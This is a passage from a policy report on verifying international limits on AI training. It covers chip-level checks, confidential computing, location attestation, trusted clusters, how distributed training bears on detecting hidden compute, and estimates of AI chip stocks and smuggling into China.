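Network taps can record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, but rival states would still have to build a facility together where they could examine the matching data without exposing it. Other proposed checks run inside the AI chip or in a secure processor beside it. All of these checks depend on hardware that both sides trust, and advanced chips are unusually hard to trust.

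### Why a rival's chip is hard to inspect

An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. In theory, an examiner could scan the top layer with a microscope, strip it off and repeat this for each layer below. The examiner would then have to compare the images with the declared design, and Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an open research problem. Examining one chip also wouldn't verify the others, since nobody knows how to show that two chips are identical.

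Destroying a sample of chips to inspect them can still help if a violator has to alter many. But a single altered chip might be enough to leak secrets from a protected group of servers. If that chip were one of 100,000, destroying 1,000 would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and give only a 1% chance of finding it.

Watching the chips being designed and made would avoid this problem but expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Examiners can reliably image older, simpler, single-layer chips, but those chips are much slower.

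Each country would have reason to doubt that the other's chips kept accurate logs. The Chinese government might also suspect that Nvidia chips in China leaked its secrets. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia replied that the chips contain no "kill switches" or back doors.

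### Logging built into the chip

The best-known proposal for on-chip logging is Shavit's, which takes random snapshots of a chip's memory. Some of the necessary parts exist. Nvidia's H100 has a private key in its hardware that it can use to prove its identity, and some chips have secure boot, which checks that the firmware is genuine before running it. But Harack and colleagues call the snapshot function speculative and not yet available.

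Baker and colleagues think that on-chip functions could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of all the methods they consider. They say that engineers would need to develop open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot and tamper protection, and that chipmakers would have to adopt them in their leading products. Researchers would also need a protocol for establishing which code and data a chip was using, even if the Prover tried to disguise them.

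New on-chip functions would take at least a few years to reach data centres. Once production began, the changeover could be fast. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had the function, these chips would provide 62% of capacity after one year and 85% after two. But older chips with the combined capacity of tens of millions of H100s could still be in use, and an agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the changeover.

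### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's machine without revealing the data to that party. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes its software and signs the hash with its private key, and the user checks the signature to confirm that the expected program is running. The user sends encrypted data only after this check, and the chip decrypts it internally. Under a treaty, similar signed statements could record which code and data went into a training run.

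Nvidia has offered confidential computing since its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. It advertises that the later Blackwell generation can do this across large clusters at close to normal speed. But verifying a treaty requires more security than protecting a cloud customer does, because the owner of the machines is the party being checked. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia's Hopper version is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A government that extracted a chip's private key could use it to sign false statements.

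Recent attacks on related systems show that this is a practical concern. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on Intel and AMD server processors that requires control of the server and a device attached to its memory. A Prover has the same physical control over its own data centre, although these processors are not AI chips. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers found an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, because the attestation protocol confirms the software but not which machine is at the other end.

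Harack and colleagues suggest having each chip answer a coded challenge every few seconds, so that nobody could take it offline to tamper with it unnoticed. AI chips often fail, so a missed answer would justify an inspection but not an accusation. The challenges would also be useless if the Prover had copied a chip's key beforehand. Inspectors would therefore have to be present at installation, and the parties might also need to monitor how the chips are made and transported.

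### Location from signal delay

A chip can also use its private key to help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. A Prover can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so the method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Several servers together can narrow down the area.

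This method is closer to use than the other on-chip checks. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s with ordinary cloud servers. It also cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system could be introduced in as little as six months. The system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

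The United States may require location checks to stop chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would allow these checks to use inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Congress was still considering it in November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

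A location check that catches smugglers might not stop a government. If the key stays inside the chip, forwarding a challenge to a distant chip only adds delay. But a government that extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, published in 2026, warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Location checks also cannot find unregistered chips or show what a registered chip is computing.

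### A secure processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would monitor an AI chip from a secure processor attached to it, rather than from within the chip. An enclosure around both might destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. MIRI points out that such a processor could be easier to make than an AI chip because its work would be less demanding. It might therefore be simple enough for both sides to inspect, and they might not need to trust the AI chip itself.

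In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2026, MIRI still described it as a proposed design. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with network taps and warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip, so only weaker versions could simply be retrofitted. They also list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers have yet to develop. An enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a government with plenty of time and many copies to practise on.

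Another proposal is to make chips that can run models but not train them. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, which would probably be inefficient for training. MIRI cautions that a determined state might use them for training anyway, so chips made for a treaty would need to be designed specifically to prevent it.

### A trusted cluster

Harack and colleagues propose housing the trusted cluster, the computers that would check confidential records, in a neutral data centre hosted by a third country or run by an international institution. Both rivals would inspect and monitor the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Either side might also have the right to wipe or destroy the memory in an emergency.

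The facility could be fairly small. Re-running 0.1% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s between two and three days at half their peak speed. The facility would be hard to secure, however, because it would handle some of both countries' most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues know of no public, robust solution to its security problems. They say nobody believes any existing civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that reaching that level of security would take years.

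Disconnecting the cluster from outside networks would make leaks less likely. But both governments would want to monitor the building continuously, which requires sending some information out. The cluster would also need AI chips, which one side would probably have designed and the other could not fully inspect. A hidden back door in a chip might still produce a false result, even if isolation stopped it from leaking secrets.

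Harack and colleagues think construction of a jointly trusted facility could plausibly begin immediately, but also write that it is "not yet fully clear that building such a facility is possible". Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Many methods that could otherwise be added to existing data centres depend on such infrastructure, including the full use of network taps and the re-execution of secret work.

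### The agreements that are verifiable today

Harack and colleagues write in their summary that "many AI agreements could be implemented verifiably today". Their ratings show which ones they mean.

| Type of agreement | Example | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
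| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for data-centre computation | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

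Today, states could verify only agreements to share or pool something, none of which requires a limit on training. The "political limitations" are that a state sending knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Even an agreement to develop the riskiest AI jointly would not be verifiable today if it also banned such work everywhere else, because the parties would have to verify the ban.

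Harack and colleagues see no plan that would immediately allow robust verification of rules on AI development, though they think near-term methods might be good enough for less sensitive civilian AI. The summary is therefore consistent with the ratings, but a reader could easily take "many AI agreements" to include a compute cap.

Harack and colleagues' "yes" after five years is a forecast that several research projects will succeed. They also think a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable enough for political purposes in about one year, and that wider coverage would probably take one to three years of intense effort. Both of their schemes for checking computation in detail require a neutral data centre. If such a data centre proved impossible, the programme could run for the full five years and still fail.

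### Physical access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term. They call verification of many agreements "likely feasible", even if states need it very soon, because physical access can often replace technology that still needs years of research. How well this works depends on what the Verifier is trying to find out.

Inspectors and cameras work well for counting chips, since they can do much of what location attestation would do. Harack and colleagues expect little sensitive information to leak, because an inspector who walks through a data centre would mostly see the layout, equipment and cables. The main limit is scale, since even one detailed inspection of a large data centre might be a substantial task, and frequently inspecting every chip in the world would be infeasible.

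Inspectors with physical access can also help rule out large training runs by enforcing bandwidth limits between groups of chips. These limits are much more useful with a high cap on training than with the lower ceiling in the MIRI draft. A group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in six months, but would need five years for 10^25 and 50 years for 10^26. The limits may do little against reinforcement learning, and Scher and Thiergart write that verifying the absence of large training runs "appears difficult" overall.

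Giving assessors more access to code, training data or model weights makes the problem worse, because these are the secrets the Prover wants to protect. Human assessors could examine them in a closed building and report only whether the Prover complied. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect source code under tight controls. But assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. They also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. A person could also read only a tiny part of a large training dataset.

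Physical access therefore supports the claim that states could soon count declared chips and restrict how they are connected. Checking what a confidential training run did would still require a trusted cluster.

### One scheme from start to finish

Harack and colleagues describe a complete scheme for checking the work of a data centre. The table applies it to a compute cap and gives the status of each step in 2026. Under the scheme, states could record the work in either of two ways, or use both.

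| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Inspectors check all the equipment in the Prover's data centre, then use cameras and seals to detect changes | Available |
| The parties block or monitor every route by which data could enter or leave | Retrofittable, but unproven against a state |
| Recording by confidential computing: the chips sign hashes of the code, data and results | Available on recent chips; security against a state that owns them is a future step |
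| Recording by network taps: separate devices hash the traffic | Retrofittable, but researchers had not built a demonstration device by June 2026 |
| The Prover keeps the full records and later sends encrypted copies to the neutral data centre | Available |
| Computers in the neutral data centre confirm that the records match the hashes | The calculation is available; the facility is a future step |
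| Computers there re-run parts of the training and test whether the records are genuine and the run is below the cap | Future: needs the facility and reliable tests for false training records |
| The neutral data centre reports the result to both sides and deletes the records | Future: needs the facility |

Without the future steps, the Verifier would have an inventory of the chips, a monitored building and an archive of hashes. It could work out the site's training capacity, but could not confirm what training had taken place.

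The archive could still be useful, because a cheating state would risk exposure once a trusted facility opened. But a check three years later would not deter a government that expected its new model to decide the competition before then. The Prover could also claim to have lost the records.

Power meters would fill only part of the gap. Detectors can recognise training from its power use without a trusted cluster, but measuring how much hidden work a chip could be doing is harder without re-execution. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, a meter without re-execution would add nothing, because it could not rule out any hidden work that would fit into the chip's spare time.

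The parties could still restrict how chips are connected. Harack and colleagues call such restrictions blunt controls. These controls reveal little about the Prover's work and need no trusted cluster, and Scher and Thiergart calculate that they could make a forbidden run about a hundred times more expensive. But Harack and colleagues think that blunt controls alone probably cannot enforce a true ban on very large models. The controls could also slow permitted work, and the hardware might be hard to rearrange if the parties later changed the cap.

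## Does a forbidden training run need a large data centre?

The checks described so far apply to data centres that the Verifier knows about. To rule out training anywhere else, many proposals have assumed that frontier training needs clusters of chips so large that outsiders can detect them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes this assumption as common. Wasil and colleagues, for example, rely on it when they propose finding secret data centres by their heat and power use.

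### Why training seemed to need one site

In ordinary training, the chips combine their gradients after every step. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, has a gradient of about 200 gigabytes. A data-centre link carrying 400 gigabits a second can send this in four seconds. An internet connection of 300 megabits a second, roughly the download speed of an American household, would take an hour and a half. Over 10,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 20 months at that speed. Rahman adds that a single site lets technicians maintain all the hardware in one place and makes it easier to recover when chips fail.

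Large data centres are conspicuous. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would draw about 160 megawatts, roughly the amount used by 130,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think data centres of this size are hard to hide, and point out that the public already knows about many of them.

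### Training across many sites

Distributed training means training one model on chips at separate sites. In the most common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their results. If they average every hundred steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. Sebastian Stich described the basic method in 2019, and Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted it to large language models in 2023 under the name DiLoCo. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, so a distributed run needs more chips or more time than a run at one site.

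Developers already train frontier models across a few large data centres with fast private connections; Scher and Thiergart cite Google's Gemini as an example. Splitting training this way does little to help a violator hide, because each site is still large. Training across many small sites with ordinary internet connections would be much harder to detect, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it at the frontier. Rahman identifies Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's ceiling and about a two-hundredth of 10^26.

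*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, which is spread over several clusters, from "decentralised" training, which runs on computers that volunteers contribute. Policy discussions often confuse the two. Decentralised training has no single operator that a government could order to stop. A state secretly breaking a treaty would more probably use distributed training, since it would want to control every site.

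*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption that training needs large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and warns that it could fail within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

### Tracking chips or tracking sites

Scher and Thiergart responded to this problem in 2024 by recommending that verifiers concentrate on chips. They give three arguments.

The main difficulty for verification is that a state could probably hide a data centre that matters to a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips, split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about six megawatts, too little to stand out. They think a state would accept the loss of efficiency from splitting the run, and that even a 30% increase in cost would be well within its budget. They also cite an estimate that the world had about 500 data centres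 above ten megawatts, each with enough power for 5,000 of these chips.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that a rule covering every data centre would be costly and intrusive. More than 80% of the power that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors would have to visit many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. The chips' narrow supply chain also makes them easier to track from the start. Scher and Thiergart still want verifiers to watch data-centre construction as well, and think that watching data centres might be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

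The figure of 500 data centres comes from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which gave a range of 335 to 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten still relied on that range in July 2026, but note that it was probably too low even in 2023 because it missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The count also includes data centres with no AI chips.

The number of chips in the world sets a rough upper limit on the number of AI sites today. If the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, the 32 million outside the largest data centres could fill at most 3,200 sites of 10,000 each. The power needed for a given amount of computing is falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a ten-megawatt site could hold about four times as much computing capacity after three years.

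The other main studies also try not to depend on large sites:

- Shavit's inspectors draw chips from a register, so the calculation does not change if the Prover spreads its chips over many buildings. Visiting them would take longer.
- Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work well, so the monitoring hardware they propose would have to go into small data centres too, and therefore into far more buildings.
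- Baker and colleagues include scattered chips in their search for undeclared compute, but accept that extreme decentralisation would undermine the layers of verification that work through the chips. Their other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Rahman also favours tracking chips, and considers it especially effective against distributed training, which is less efficient and so forces a violator to obtain more chips. But a Verifier still has to search for places where unregistered chips are running, and distributed training makes those places smaller. Gaps in the chip register therefore matter more than they would if every forbidden run needed a large building.

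### The cluster definition in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires states to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster". Its 2025 text defined this as a set of chips that had a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and were in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or networked to work together. The drafters chose that speed because it is slower than the connections developers normally use for training but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

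In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), MIRI announced that this definition had a gap. Rahman's simulations, published in full the following month, suggest that a network of sites, each below the registration limit, could carry out a training run above the draft's ceiling. The draft already prohibited such a network because its chips would be working together, but the prohibition was hard to enforce because the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

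MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A cluster now also counts as covered if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. In the usual form of distributed training, each site must hold a complete copy of the model, so limiting the memory limits the size of the model. MIRI estimates that the change would force a violator to use about five times as many sites. It would also require some honest owners to register before they reached 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, because many newer chips have more memory than an H100.

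MIRI writes that the amendment closes the loophole. Rahman's paper is more cautious. It says that combining limits on memory and computing capacity substantially raises the cost of evasion, but that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient by themselves and that monitoring internet traffic or capping its speed would probably help little.

MIRI nevertheless considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a network secret, for three reasons. States would collect most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a hidden network. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians to set them up and maintain them, and any technician might report the network. Inspectors who visited one site might find evidence that led them to the others. Parshall adds that electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice an unusual installation.

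These reasons are more convincing for a very large run than for a small one. A run only slightly above the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer chips and sites than a frontier run, so fewer people would know about it and inspectors would have fewer chances to find it.

The simulations are also uncertain because Rahman extrapolates their main efficiency estimates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights to models 10 to 300 times as large. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures much less certain above 10^26 FLOP. Most of the extrapolations assume that distributed training will work worse at larger scales, though a few other assumptions, such as an ample supply of training data, favour the violator.

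The draft also tries to limit how many places inspectors must visit. States may not spread their declared chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the coalition's technical body can order them to use fewer. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach every covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. These rules help with declared chips, but a state running a secret network would ignore them.

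### What outsiders can see at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a data centre's appearance changes as it shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place because the chips fit in a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the installation fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features.

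Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in the sample and missed every one below. This was a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hid its data centres, outsiders could not rule out sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

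Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall's smallest case, 16 H100s, uses about as much power as 20 American households, so it would stand out on a residential meter. It would also be unusual for a business because it runs day and night. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains continuously has one close to 1. Of 796 larger buildings in one set of measurements, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

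Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The provincial utility compared the power it sent down its lines with the amount customers' meters recorded, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

A small cluster is harder to identify if it shares an electricity meter with a much larger consumer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal a 16-chip cluster. Fewer than 1,000 could conceal a cluster of 2,048 chips, and about 50 industrial sites could conceal one of 20,000.

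Inspectors could visit these candidate sites at random. Finding one cluster would be enough to expose the network, so the IAEA's sampling formula applies, with N as the number of candidate sites and D as the number that hide a cluster. If 100 of the 235,000 sites hid one, inspectors would need about 6,900 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten did, they would need about 61,000. Splitting a run into smaller clusters increases the number of places where the violator could hide them, but also the number of clusters that inspectors could find.

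Parshall calculates how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of exposing a run within two years, which is also the time allowed for the run:

| Size of the run | Inspections a year if it uses 16-chip clusters | Inspections a year if it uses 2,048-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 330 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 330 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 80 |

For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's calculation does not include the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. A run of that size would need so few sites that random inspections would have to cover a large share of all candidate sites.

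The figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit and that the electricity records are genuine. Parshall explicitly assumes genuine records, but for a government policing its own territory. If rival states were verifying each other's compliance, the Prover would supply the records and could falsify them. Chinese inspectors would also need American electricity data and access to thousands of American businesses, most of which would have nothing to do with AI.

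### How many places to watch

The table shows how the search grows as the smallest site that matters shrinks. The second column divides the world's 44 million H100-equivalents by the size of the site to give the largest number of such sites they could fill. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgment of how hard these sites would be to find.

| H100-equivalents per site | Most sites the world's chips could fill | Existing places of similar size or power use | Difficulty of finding them |
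|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 440 | About 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres | Unclear |
| 100 | 440,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2.75 million | About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States alone | Likely to be challenging |

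If a forbidden run needed 100,000 chips in one place, each side could watch a few hundred sites, mostly by satellite. If clusters of 16 chips are enough, the places that might hold them include hundreds of thousands of ordinary buildings in one country. A Verifier with a complete register would already know where the chips were and would not have to search these buildings. If the register omitted 1% of the world's capacity, the missing chips could fill 44 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or 27,500 sites of 16.

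## How many AI chips are already unaccounted for?

No public register lists the AI chips that would already exist when an agreement took effect, so negotiators would have to start from estimates. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI later put sales up to the end of 2025 at 20 million. One quarter of growth could account for the difference, since Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock would have reached 49 million by the end of September 2026, rather than the 40 million implied by the past year's slower growth.

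### How analysts count the world's chips

Most chip companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from financial figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI does this for each designer. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue by price. AMD disclosed that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and its main model cost between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would be the revenue from between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. For Google's chips, Epoch estimates what Google paid Broadcom, the company that arranges production, and divides that by an estimated price per chip.

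Amazon's chips are harder to count because Amazon mostly uses them itself or rents them out. Satellite data and company statements suggest that about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips are at two sites built for Anthropic. You et al. think this is roughly half of the total, which they put at two to three million. That one-million-chip range is equivalent to about 670,000 H100s, as much as Epoch AI's central estimate of the total computing capacity smuggled into China.

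Most of Epoch AI's sales figures have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 either way. If the same were true of the world total, the stock at the end of 2025 would be between 13 and 30 million, though errors for different companies probably partly cancel out. The ownership figures based on these sales cover only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Cumulative sales also include chips that have since broken.

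The split between countries is less certain than the total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates China's share at about 10% from customs records and domestic production, which would give China about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, a higher figure partly because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

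Estimates of China's chip stock also depend on whether they include chips stored in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so including them would raise a total of two million H100-equivalents by 30%.

### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

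The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing capacity. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's capacity. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China.

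The estimate combines two calculations. One uses export-side evidence, namely indictments and press investigations of missing chips. Epoch AI's list of these cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of the capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips, appeared to have 50,000 fewer of them in its data centres than it had imported.

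Epoch AI discounts these allegations, because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales them up for cases that nobody has discovered. In simplified form, the calculation is

T = A × r / d,

where T is the total smuggled, A the capacity in the known cases, r the share of the reporting that is accurate and d the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives an A of about 190,000. With Epoch AI's median values of 80% for r and 25% for d, T is about 600,000, close to the 530,000 that its full simulation produces.

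Nearly all the uncertainty comes from d. If 10% of smuggling is detected, the formula gives 1.5 million, and if 80% is detected, it gives 190,000. No data on chips can settle which rate is right. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its upper bound for d is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

The other calculation starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. It then adds chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer, which it thinks are about 18% of the total. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of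 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the export side. The averaged range is narrower than either original, which would be fully justified only if the two simulations' errors were unrelated. But both simulations use some of the same press investigations, and Epoch AI thinks they probably count some of the same chips. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

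### Other estimates and new evidence

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated smuggling in 2024 alone. They simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large volumes directly and re-export some of them. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

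For its report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only restricted chips that public documents mention explicitly. Chinese procurement records showed universities and research institutes buying 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. If the shipped chips cost the same on average as the 56 in the procurement records, C4ADS traced about 500 chips in all. It writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

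| Estimate | Period | Amount reaching China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Extrapolates from a few reported cases |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Guesses the share of smuggling that comes to light |
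| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | About 500 chips, from prices | Misses everything that documents do not name |

The first three estimates roughly agree, but their agreement is weak evidence because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its number of dealers for 2024 and its typical sales per dealer from CNAS. C4ADS's count doesn't rely on their assumptions, and its total is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's. The gap shows how few smuggled chips leave a trace that outsiders can tie to a particular buyer or shipment.

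Later evidence has made the Megaspeed case less clear. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

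If the missing chips never went to China, the simplified formula gives about 430,000 instead of 600,000. Other reports suggest a higher total. Two people cited by The Information said one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases, though some chips may be included in both counts.

Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on cases where someone was caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, explain that such gaps also have innocent causes, because China records where goods were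 made, whereas an exporting country records where it sends them, and that the figures include ordinary servers. They still think many of the shipments contained AI chips, because the average price per unit from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000.

Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be about 900,000 H100s at the power use Parshall assumes, or more computing capacity if many of the chips are newer. Their analysis runs to December 2026, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's lower median for the end of 2025. They believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, in which case trade data from Southeast Asia would not cover the main route.

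### Four kinds of unaccounted chip

Smuggled chips are a small part of what an initial inventory would have to cover, although they attract the most attention. Discussions of "missing" chips often lump together groups that pose different problems.

**Some chips have owners unknown to outsiders.** These include most smuggled chips, because shell companies and dealers separate the recorded buyer from the real one. Even the Chinese government may not have a full list. According to financing documents that Grunewald describes, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. The problem extends beyond China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners.

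**Chips known to their own government but not to its rivals.** A government knows about its own military and intelligence systems, and it can order companies to hand over purchase records. A rival sees much less. Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI computing clusters. For China, it counted only verified systems and treated the result as a lower bound. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. There is no public estimate of how much capacity belongs in this group.

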